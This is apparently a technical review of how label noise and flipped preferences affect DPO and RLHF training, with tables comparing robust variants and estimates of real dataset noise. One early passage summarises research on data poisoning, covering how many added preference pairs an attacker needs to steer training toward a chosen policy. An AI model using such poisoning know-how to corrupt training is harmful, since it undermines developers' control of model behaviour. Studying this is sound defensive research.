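RLHF gets this advantage from being pessimistic about the reward, not just from having a reward model. The range of plausible rewards has to be wide enough to allow for the wrong labels, so the developer needs to know an upper limit on α. Ordinary RLHF doesn't include this pessimism, and the bound doesn't show that it would tolerate corruption better than DPO.

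In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) count how many pairs an attacker would have to add to a dataset to make training produce a chosen policy. The further that policy is from the reference policy, the more pairs the attacker needs for DPO relative to RLHF, which favours DPO. They study only added pairs, so their analysis doesn't directly measure the effect of flipped labels.

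The comparison also has little force for large datasets. It relies on a lower limit for DPO that is positive only if

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,D^2>\bar n$$

where D is roughly the distance between the parameters of the chosen policy and the reference, n̄ is the number of existing pairs, and λ is the weight of an additional penalty on parameter changes. With 60,000 pairs and λ = 1, D would have to exceed about 129, although each response's feature vector has a length of at most 1. Nika and colleagues consider the requirement unrestrictive because an attacker's policy usually differs greatly from the reference, but these numbers suggest otherwise. Plain DPO has no such penalty, so λ is zero and the limit disappears. Staying close to the reference is also a mixed blessing, since it can equally slow learning from correct labels.

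### Assumptions that make recovery possible

Many combinations of clean probability and flip rate can produce the same observed share of wins for a pair. If fewer than half the labels on each pair are flipped, we can tell which response is better, but not by how much. If A wins 70% of the time and the flip rate is known to be at most 30%, the clean probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1, and the reward difference anywhere from 0.85 to infinity.

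Recovering the regularized optimum therefore requires an assumption about how label errors vary between pairs. The simplest assumption is that every pair has the same error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead assumes that the chance of a flip depends on the content of the pair, and estimates that relationship during training. According to Luo and colleagues, this method is consistent only if its model of the flips is correct.

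Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the labels. For example, if the gold reward doesn't depend on length, any effect of length on the labels is bias, and a developer can subtract it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies this independence as the assumption behind a common correction of reward models. Without it, a developer can estimate only the sum of the bias and the real value of length from the labels.

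On MultiPref the longer response is sometimes better, so the assumption fails. Counting every win by a longer response as bias gave an estimated bias strength of 0.99, while *BA-DPO* estimated it at between 0.69 and 0.81. R-DPO, which penalizes length directly, overcorrected and made the policy prefer shorter responses on the affected pairs.

Knowing where the bias occurs can be enough to identify the gold reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses feedback that is biased on a fixed subset of prompts. With a limited number of labels, a learner may be unable to distinguish two possible gold rewards. If an oracle flags the biased prompts, the learner can use its labels where they are informative and tell the two apart. For a length bias, informative labels could come from pairs of equal length, in which the bias cancels, but those pairs cannot show whether a longer answer is worth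 the extra length.

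## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

To measure how label noise affects DPO, researchers randomly flip a chosen share of trusted labels before training. In theory, a flip rate of ε multiplies small inferred reward differences by 1 − 2ε. If training changes the policy only moderately, its improvement over the starting model should shrink by about the same factor. A flip rate of 10% should leave about 80% of the improvement from clean labels, a rate of 30% should leave about 40%, and a rate of 45% should leave about 10%.

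### Film reviews at a 40% flip rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind alongside their theorem for rDPO, the debiased version of DPO. They had a GPT-2 model write four continuations of each film-review opening, which gave six possible pairs per opening, and used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped 40% of the labels and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each. The table shows the average gold reward of newly generated reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1.

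| Steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Plain DPO ended at 0.88, while rDPO matched the clean-label score throughout. cDPO, which smooths the labels, ended below plain DPO, as expected, because it shrinks the inferred differences a second time.

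The scores average 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly every review must have scored close to 0 or 1. About 12% of reviews came out negative at the end of training, compared with about 28% at step 400. Repeated training on the same wrong labels can't explain that low point, because one pass through the 10,000 pairs takes 625 steps and no pair had been repeated by step 400. The dip may be an accident of one run, since the standard deviations measure the spread among reviews, not among training runs.

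The test doesn't match the theorem it accompanies, because the clean labels were always correct instead of being sampled from a Bradley–Terry model. After 40% of the labels are flipped, the better review is preferred 60% of the time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. With unlimited labels on a pair, plain DPO's optimum would therefore be an implicit reward lead of about 0.41, whatever the gold rewards. Given the right flip rate, rDPO would undo the effect of the flips and push the lead toward infinity, as DPO does on always-correct labels. This still scores well on average reward, which ignores the KL divergence. The experiment shows that rDPO can find the better responses when 40% of the labels are wrong, but it isn't evidence that rDPO finds the regularized optimum.

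Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also trained reward models on the flipped labels and optimized policies against them with PPO. This two-stage method scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with flipped ones, a larger drop than DPO's. Smoothing the labels for the reward model raised the score to 0.87, although smoothing had hurt DPO. Debiasing the labels raised it to 0.94.

### How fast plain DPO declines

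Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) came closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a gold reward model from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used it to relabel Anthropic's dialogue pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. They then mixed flips into the preference probabilities at rates of 30% and 45%, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and evaluated the results with the same gold reward model. The table gives the figures for plain DPO.

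| Flip rate | Gain in gold reward | Share of clean-label gain | Predicted share | Wins against starting model | Wins against dataset's preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22 | 100% | 100% | 78.6% | 47.9% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 54% | 40% | 66.0% | 32.3% |
| 45% | 0.14 | 11% | 10% | 52.1% | 23.1% |

The prediction is nearly exact when 45% of the labels are flipped, but it underestimates the gain at 30%. One likely reason is that the gain levels off as a policy concentrates on good responses, so halving the implicit rewards reduces the gain by less than half.

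The pattern is similar on safety data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained the same Pythia model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two answers is safer. They treated the dataset's own labels as clean and flipped up to 30% of them. MD-Judge, an automatic safety classifier, flagged 73.3% of the untrained model's answers to the test prompts as unsafe. After DPO, the share was 57.1% with no flips, 60.8% with 10%, 66.3% with 20% and 69.1% with 30%. At these three noise levels, DPO therefore kept 77%, 43% and 26% of its clean-label improvement, while the predictions were 80%, 60% and 40%. The improvement shrank faster than predicted, but with no sudden collapse.

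The scores from a second safety classifier were less regular. It flagged 19.2% of answers when no training labels were flipped and 17.4% when 10% were. Wrong labels are unlikely to have made the model safer, so differences of a few points in these experiments probably mean little.

Gao, Alon and Metzler report a much steeper drop, in which 10 percentage points more noise could lower the win rate against the reference policy by 30 points. That rate can only hold over the steepest part of the curve. Labels with 50% noise carry no information, so a policy trained on them should win about half of its comparisons. The win rate can therefore fall by at most about 50 points as noise rises from 0 to 50%, an average of 10 points for every 10 points of noise. In Zhang and colleagues' test, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell by about 4 points per 10 points of noise up to a flip rate of 30%,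 and by about 9 points per 10 after that.

Im and Li used a different measure, how accurately the implicit reward ranks the answers on new examples, and found a different pattern as label noise increased. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that either fit or don't fit a given behaviour. They chose these datasets because the labels are cleaner than those in Anthropic's dialogue data. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points, trained for two epochs and averaged the results over 10 runs.

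Accuracy stayed high at low flip rates and then fell increasingly steeply towards 50%. It stayed high up to a larger flip rate when the model's embeddings of the two kinds of statement were farther apart. The distance between the two centres was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between parties who cannot communicate), compared with 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the decline soon became nearly a straight line. IPO gave similar results.

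The effect of flipped labels also depended on the model. The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model separated both kinds of statement more widely and tolerated flips best, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and did worst. In simulations with 512-dimensional embeddings, Im and Li separately varied the size of the training set, from 200 to 2,000, and the tightness of the clusters. With more data or tighter clusters, accuracy stayed high at larger flip rates.

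These curves agree with the main idea of Im and Li's theorem, although its strict conditions don't hold for real embeddings. They also fit the steadier losses in the other experiments, because a ranking can stay correct despite random flips while the policy moves less probability to better responses. Someone who tracked only ranking accuracy could conclude that a 20% flip rate is harmless when the generated text is already noticeably worse.

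### Correcting for the flip rate

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on the same data. Each score below is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred response.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| cDPO | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| rDPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| Reward distillation (Fisch and colleagues) | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
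| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

rDPO beat plain DPO by 6 points at a flip rate of 30% but lost by 5 points with no flips. The two methods are identical when rDPO's assumed flip rate is zero, so unless the gap is due to chance, the assumed rate must have been positive even for clean labels. With unlimited data, such an overestimate would raise the gold reward by exaggerating every preference. In this experiment, however, rDPO's gain in gold reward was lower than DPO's, 1.05 compared with 1.22. A plausible cause is that rDPO does poorly on pairs with a single label, where the policy can keep widening the margin between the two responses without learning anything about other responses.

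At a 45% flip rate, the correction did not improve results. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a hundredfold increase in data at that rate. The rDPO loss gives the recorded label a weight of 5.5 and the opposite label a weight of −4.5, which greatly amplifies random variation in the labels.

On the safety data, rDPO made little difference for the Pythia model. At a flip rate of 30%, MD-Judge flagged 65.7% of answers after rDPO and 69.1% after DPO. With no flips, the figures were 57.8% and 57.1%. Liu and colleagues don't state which flip rate rDPO assumed. With larger models and no flips, however, rDPO did far better than DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of unsafe answers was 6.6% with rDPO and 26.6% with DPO. In theory, overestimating the flip rate should have this effect, because the measure rewards moving further towards safe answers and doesn't count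 the distance from the reference policy.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) report the least favourable results for rDPO in *PLC-DPO*. They treated the labels of two public preference datasets as clean, flipped 20% or 30% of them and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. A separate reward model compared each method with plain DPO trained on the same labels. The scores are win rates averaged over three benchmarks, so 50% means a method did as well as plain DPO.

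| Dataset | Flip rate | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 0% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 25.9% | 50.0% |
| Nectar | 20% | 44.4% | 51.8% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar | 30% | 48.1% | 54.3% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| ORPO-mix | 0% | 50.0% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| ORPO-mix | 20% | 40.2% | 50.6% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 41.5% | 51.9% | 68.7% | 69.5% |

The method labeled rDPO never beat plain DPO here, even with 30% of labels flipped, but it may not be the debiased loss. In their list of baselines, Cho and colleagues credit rDPO to the paper that introduced R-DPO, which penalizes length, and they give no assumed flip rate. If these figures describe R-DPO, we have no reason to expect it to resist random flips.

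The most favourable evidence from real labels comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, who proposed rDPO. They used Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips, and rDPO worked best with an assumed rate of 10%. With a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, rDPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. Together, these experiments suggest that rDPO can help when the assumed rate is about right and the true rate isn't too close to 50%, but they don't support using it by default.

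### Methods that don't need the flip rate

DP3O, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, first trains a separate reward model on the same pairs, then trains the policy on a mixture of the recorded labels and the reward model's predicted probabilities. It was the best offline method in their test at all three flip rates, but it doesn't remove the bias. A reward model fitted to flipped labels learns the flipped probabilities. With unlimited data, DP3O would therefore have the same target policy as plain DPO, so its advantage must come from overfitting less.

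Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on randomly flipped labels, using the same underlying network and optimization for both. The policy memorized the labels completely, while the reward model did no better than guessing. Flipped labels therefore harm DPO in two ways. They weaken the average signal, as the theory predicts, and the policy memorizes individual wrong labels. At a flip rate of 30%, DP3O outperformed rDPO even though only rDPO tries to correct the average signal, so memorization seems to matter a great deal.

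Iterative DPO did much worse than plain DPO when many labels were flipped. It trains a reward model, uses it to pick the best and worst of several new responses from the policy, trains the policy on those pairs and repeats the process. With clean labels, this gave the highest score in the table. At a flip rate of 45%, the policy won only 24% of comparisons with its own starting model after the first round and 17% after the third, while plain DPO still won 52%. According to Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO suffers because it treats the reward model's rankings as certain, even when that model has learned little from the noisy labels. Each round can then build on the mistakes of the previous one.

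Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose DPO-PRO, which guards against errors in the preference probabilities. For each pair, it takes an estimated probability q and trains against the least favourable value within

$$q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where a larger ρ allows for larger errors. In effect, this moves the policy's target for the pair towards 1/2 by the value of that square root. If q is already closer to 1/2 than that, the target is exactly 1/2, and the policy learns no preference between the two responses. At ρ = 0.1, this happens whenever q lies between about 0.35 and 0.65.

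The DPO-PRO experiments fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, served as the gold reward and supplied Bradley–Terry probabilities. The experiments mixed in flipped labels at rates of 30% and 60%. The table gives the average gold reward of the trained model's responses.

| Method | No flips | 30% | 60% |
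|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 781 | 656 | 499 |

In Kim and colleagues' results at 30% noise, DPO and Dr. DPO both scored higher than all three versions of DPO-PRO. This contradicts their statement that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on the measures based on the gold reward. GPT-4o-mini, their second judge, also rated plain DPO above every version of DPO-PRO when no labels were flipped, though by as little as half a point.

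DPO-PRO did best at a flip rate of 60%, but this result doesn't test learning from noisy labels in the usual sense. Once more than half the labels are wrong, the majority favours the worse response, so a method that learns nothing does better than one that learns from the labels. At this rate, every preference probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's target is then 1/2 on every pair, so it should leave the policy close to where it started.

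If its score of 499 is roughly that of the starting model, these results also fit the predicted decline. Plain DPO would then have gained 378 with no flips, gained 230 at a flip rate of 30% and lost 99 at 60%. The changes at 30% and 60% are 61% and −26% of the gain with no flips, compared with predictions of 40% and −20%.

In a second experiment, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote reward functions for a program that allocates phone calls to mothers in a health scheme. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the original preferences and the final verdicts. With no labels flipped, the reward functions from plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against those in the training data, compared with 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With 30% of labels flipped, plain DPO fell to 45.0%, while Dr. DPO rose to 54.8% and DPO-PRO to 63.9%. Flipping labels adds no information that could explain DPO-PRO's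 rise of 29 points. Either the evaluation was very noisy, or training on the cleaner labels led the model to write reward functions with some feature that GPT-4o-mini rated poorly.

Dr. DPO, the comparison method in several of these papers, uses a worst-case objective meant to make training less sensitive to high-loss pairs. CompassDPO also targets high-loss pairs. After a warm-up period, it partly reverses the loss on a few pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts, and it limits the influence of the highest-loss pairs in each batch.

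Dr. DPO and CompassDPO both did far better than plain DPO on the safety data. With no flips, MD-Judge flagged 17.0% of the Pythia model's answers after Dr. DPO and 13.0% after CompassDPO. At a flip rate of 30%, it flagged 32.0% and 22.1%. Dr. DPO thus kept 74% of the improvement it made with clean labels and CompassDPO kept 85%, while plain DPO kept only 26%.

But with 30% of labels flipped, both methods still beat plain DPO trained on clean labels, which left 57.1% of answers unsafe. Most of their advantage also appeared with clean labels, so it can't come mainly from handling flips. Plain DPO may have trained too little, since this setup used one epoch and a low learning rate. The measure also favours refusing. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, CompassDPO refused harmless but difficult requests more often than DPO did, though less often than Dr. DPO.

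### Flips on a sorted few

PLC-DPO tries to identify the flipped labels, which is a harder task than these methods attempt. It compares the labelled winner's lead in implicit reward with the recent average. A high lead suggests that the label is correct, so the method mainly reinforces it. A low lead suggests a flip, so the method mainly reverses the label. A lead near the average may mean that the two responses are about equally good, so the method mainly discourages a large lead in either direction.

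In the table of results on Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO matched plain DPO when no labels were flipped and won about 70% of comparisons against it when 30% were. Part of that increase comes from plain DPO getting worse, since both methods trained on the same noisy labels. ROPO did almost as well with flips, but it won only 25.9% of comparisons on Nectar without them, so treating labels as unreliable can hurt performance when the labels are good.

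Another test compared each method with the same baseline, DPO trained on the original UltraFeedback labels. The model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge compared answers to the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark.

| Method | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 54.4% | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1% | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
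| ROPO | 58.8% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the improvements at a flip rate of 20% may well be chance. Retraining adds more variation. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO on clean labels with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed run. The win rate on this benchmark averaged 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The falls of about 20 points or more for Dr. DPO and rDPO are too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller differences aren't reliable.

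How well PLC-DPO finds flipped labels depends heavily on which pairs are flipped. With random flips at a rate of 20%, a flipped pair received a higher suspicion score than an untouched one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cho and colleagues then flipped hard pairs instead, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At a rate of 5%, the flipped pair had the higher score only 29% of the time, and flipped labels had a lower average suspicion score (0.07) than the rest (0.28). At 20%, the method did no better than guessing, and at 30%, the flipped pair had the higher score 59% of the time.

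Since the score depends on how strongly the policy contradicts a label, the policy must have agreed with the flipped labels more than with the others. Cho and colleagues correctly emphasize that the total suspicion score rose with the flip rate, but this doesn't help much if the wrong pairs get the high scores.

Uniform flips are a limited test mainly because they spread errors evenly. The correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the wrong ones, so a policy trained on the whole dataset can identify many of the errors. When errors share a cause, as with annotators who always prefer longer answers, the policy learns the error too. None of these language-model experiments injected a bias of that kind.

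The starting labels are another weakness. Only Zhang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in their UltraFeedback test, started with labels generated from a known reward under the Bradley–Terry model. The other tests used labels that were always correct or labels that came with the dataset. In 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with no added flips, 22.9% of the labels conflicted with an independent reward model. By that measure, randomly flipping 30% of the labels would raise the share of wrong labels from 22.9% to 39.2%, not from zero to 30%.

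## How often real preference labels go against a gold reward

Im and Li write that HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, contains more than 25% noise. Random flips at that rate would roughly halve every small reward difference that DPO infers. But the two works they cite for the figure measured how often the labels disagree with reward models, which can happen without any flips.

### Where the 25% comes from

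Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF labels, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the rejected response from the score of the one the annotator chose, and averaged this margin over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, even though the models had trained on those pairs. As a check, they sorted the validation pairs by margin and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest.

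The other figure comes from Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, an early version of the paper that Im and Li cite. They compared the HH-RLHF labels with eight public reward models. On 7.1% of pairs, none of the models agreed with the label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. Together, these pairs made up 25.8% of the dataset, 39% of the harmlessness pairs and 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

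A single reward model gives nearly the same result. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small reward model whose training data included HH-RLHF. It scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one in 26% of pairs, compared with 43% for an earlier version not trained on HH-RLHF.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the labels in newer datasets with the scores of a reward model called FsfairX. The model disagreed with the labels on 20% to 30% of pairs in each of four general datasets. Cho and colleagues' rate for UltraFeedback, 22.9% with a different reward model, is in the same range.

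| Dataset | Source of the labels | Stand-in for the gold reward | Labels that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Average of ten reward models trained on these labels | About 25% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Panel of eight public reward models | 25.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | One reward model trained partly on these labels | 26% |
| Anthropic's annotations | Crowd workers | Anthropic researchers | About 37% |
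| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores | FsfairX | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer2 | Averaged human scores | FsfairX | 20–30% |
| TuluDPO and ORPO-mix | Mixtures of other datasets | FsfairX | 20–30% |

Disagreement was rarer in Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset in which one program in each pair has deliberately added bugs, so the better response is usually obvious. UltraFeedback includes pairs that GPT-4 scored equally, and the winner of those pairs was chosen arbitrarily.

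### Four explanations for the same rate

When two responses differ in gold reward by 1.10, Bradley–Terry labels go against the gold reward 25% of the time. In Aouad and colleagues' data, they went against it 33.6% of the time with no labels flipped. A 25% disagreement rate therefore doesn't show that any annotator made a mistake.

The table below gives four simplified datasets in which exactly or almost exactly a quarter of the labels go against the gold reward. They differ in what happens when several annotators label the same pair.

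| Cause of the 25% | Two labels on a pair agree | Ten labels on a pair all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a reward difference of 1.10, with no flips | 62.5% | 5.6% |
| Labels are always correct, then 25% are flipped at random | 62.5% | 5.6% |
| Half the pairs are ties and half have an obvious winner, with no flips | 75% | 50% |
| Every annotator makes the same mistake on a quarter of pairs | 100% | 100% |

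Repeated labels of the same pair can rule out a high rate of random flips. If a quarter of all labels were flipped, all ten annotators would rarely agree on a pair, however obvious the answer. A dataset in which all ten agree on half the pairs must have a much lower flip rate.

When every pair has the same 75% split, repeated labels cannot show whether small reward differences or random flips caused it. Finding out requires labeling pairs with an obvious winner, such as a sensible answer and a scrambled one. About a quarter of the labels on these pairs will be wrong if random flips caused the split, and almost none will be if small reward differences did. A hundred labels would usually be enough to distinguish the two causes.

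A shared mistake, like a shared preference for length, shows up only against an outside source, such as an expert or a fact check.

Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. That is close to the 62.5% in the table, but either small reward differences or random flips could produce it. Comparing the two figures also requires assuming that the researchers go against the gold reward as often as the crowd workers do.

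Mistaking close calls for flipped labels can make rDPO overcorrect. Suppose every pair has a reward difference of 1.10, which corresponds to a true preference of 75%, and a developer who has read that the data are 25% noisy sets rDPO's flip rate to 0.25. The correction then turns the 75% preference into 100%, while plain DPO would have recovered the correct 75%.

### Errors in the stand-in and differences in values

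The reward model that stands in for the gold reward also makes errors. If labels are wrong with probability e, and the reward model ranks a pair wrongly with probability m, independently of the label, they disagree with probability

$$e(1-m)+m(1-e)$$

A disagreement rate of 25% then means that 14% of labels are wrong if the reward model errs on 15% of pairs, but that no labels are wrong if it errs on 25%. The eight reward models in Yeh and colleagues' panel all picked the same response on only 44% of HH-RLHF pairs.

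The reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the label errors, though. FsfairX was trained on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, among other data, so it is a less independent check on UltraFeedback than Djuhera and colleagues claim. If a reward model has learned the annotators' bias, its rankings will match their biased labels, and the disagreement rate will understate the label error.

Two models can also agree with each other against the annotators. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo rate the HH-RLHF responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. On pairs where their reward model agreed with the annotators both before and after training on HH-RLHF, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time. On pairs where the reward model disagreed with the annotators both times, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time. Many of those labels may be wrong, but the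 two models may also share a bias.

Some disagreement comes from people wanting different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise from preference ambiguity, as when one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. If three quarters of annotators want short answers and a quarter want long ones, a gold reward that scores short answers higher will contradict 25% of labels, even though every annotator reported their own preference correctly. Asking the same people again would distinguish these differences from random mistakes, because each person would repeat their choice but the mistakes would not recur.

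Yeh and colleagues came closest to measuring actual mistakes. Three annotators relabelled 160 HH-RLHF pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and explained their choices. All eight reward models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label on some of these pairs, and the researchers judged 64% of those labels to be plain mistakes. Even if that share held for every pair whose label all eight reward models rejected, such mistakes would make up only 4.6% of the dataset.

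There may be more mistakes among the other pairs, and 160 is a small sample. But where the new annotators disagreed with one another, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to mistakes and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for a good answer. In many of the harmlessness pairs, both responses were bad, so the original annotators had no good option.

### Removing or relabelling the disputed pairs

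If disagreement often marks a bad label, removing or reversing those labels should help. Wang and colleagues found that reversing the labels with the lowest margins improved their reward models. Yeh and colleagues tested both changes with DPO, reversing the 7.1% of labels that no reward model supported and removing harmlessness pairs with little support, about 8% of the dataset. In comparisons on 100 prompts, judged by GPT-4o, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the resulting data won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data.

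Yeh and Li (2025) made a broader comparison in *Clean First, Align Later*, testing 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. In their majority-vote method, a label counts as unreliable if more than half of six reward models contradict it. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained Llama 3 model's responses.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote: remove | Majority vote: reverse | GPT-4o: remove | GPT-4o: reverse |
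|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.30 |

Removing disputed pairs by majority vote did best on all four datasets, and removing disputed pairs beat reversing them in every comparison here. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. Many had vague prompts, which reversing a label cannot fix, and some had correct labels.

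The gains were less consistent with other models. Removal by majority vote raised the score for all five base models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better labels. Another method ignored the labels and kept only 6,000 prompts that covered many topics or tasks. It got more than half of the majority vote's gain on HH-RLHF and a third of it on PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers also used each cleaned dataset for supervised training before DPO, so reversing a label changed which response the model first learned to imitate.

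On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs whose labels went against all six reward models cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair whose label went against a majority of them raised it to 8.48. This pattern is hard to explain by label quality. Variation between training runs may be large enough to account for some of the results.

On the uncleaned data, rDPO scored below DPO on all four datasets, with 4.24 compared with 6.00 on HH-RLHF. This suggests that random flips weren't the main problem, since rDPO should have done well if they were. The result isn't conclusive, because rDPO's performance depends on the flip rate it assumes.

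Djuhera and colleagues used reward scores to build UltraMix, a dataset of 190,000 pairs drawn from five others. They required the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one, and also selected pairs by prompt quality, difficulty and type of task. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but it raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 54.0% to 56.0% for a Llama model and from 59.6% to 62.1% for a Qwen model.

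Filtering by reward alone helped much less. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, keeping only the pairs whose labels matched FsfairX's ranking raised the reported average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Even these gains may be overstated, because neither of the two leaderboard scores behind each average rose by more than about 0.5. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered the averages by 1.1 and 0.7 points. Pairs with small reward gaps carry useful information, although the smaller dataset may explain part of the loss.

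### What a filter puts in place of the noise

Removing pairs whose labels conflict with a reward model's rankings tends to leave a smaller share of wrong labels than reversing those labels. Suppose 25% of labels are wrong, and the reward model ranks 15% of pairs wrongly, independently of the labels. Its rankings then conflict with 32.5% of the labels, and about a third of those labels are correct. Removing the conflicting pairs leaves 5.6% of the remaining labels wrong. Reversing their labels leaves 15% wrong, because every label then matches the reward model's ranking, including its errors.

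Removing labels that don't match the reward model has a less visible drawback. Only matching labels remain, so a 75 to 25 split on a pair becomes unanimous, and so does an even split between two equally good responses. This moves the data towards always-correct labels, for which the DPO loss has no finite minimum.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so in practice the opposing labels are on similar pairs. Removing them may well raise the average reward, as in Yeh and Li's results, but also move the policy further from the regularized optimum. Neither average reward nor win rates measure that distance.

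The filter can also add a bias that the labels did not have. Suppose the shorter response is better by 1 point, and Bradley–Terry labels favour it 73% of the time. A reward model that gives the longer response 2 extra points would rank it higher, so the filter would remove all the correct labels on such pairs and keep only the wrong ones.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* warns that learned reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* finds that human labels also underrate factuality, so neither is a safe standard.

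Using another reward model to judge the result may hide a bias that both models share. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of humans on 50 HH-RLHF examples and found good agreement, but they acknowledge that without verified labels they cannot tell how many correct labels a filter removes.

Yeh and colleagues suggest using the reward models to decide which labels people should check again. In HH-RLHF, none of their eight models supported the labels on about 11,000 pairs. Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that DPO usually treats a pair on which annotators split like one on which they all agreed. Keeping each new vote as a separate label would avoid this, because DPO would then learn from the split.
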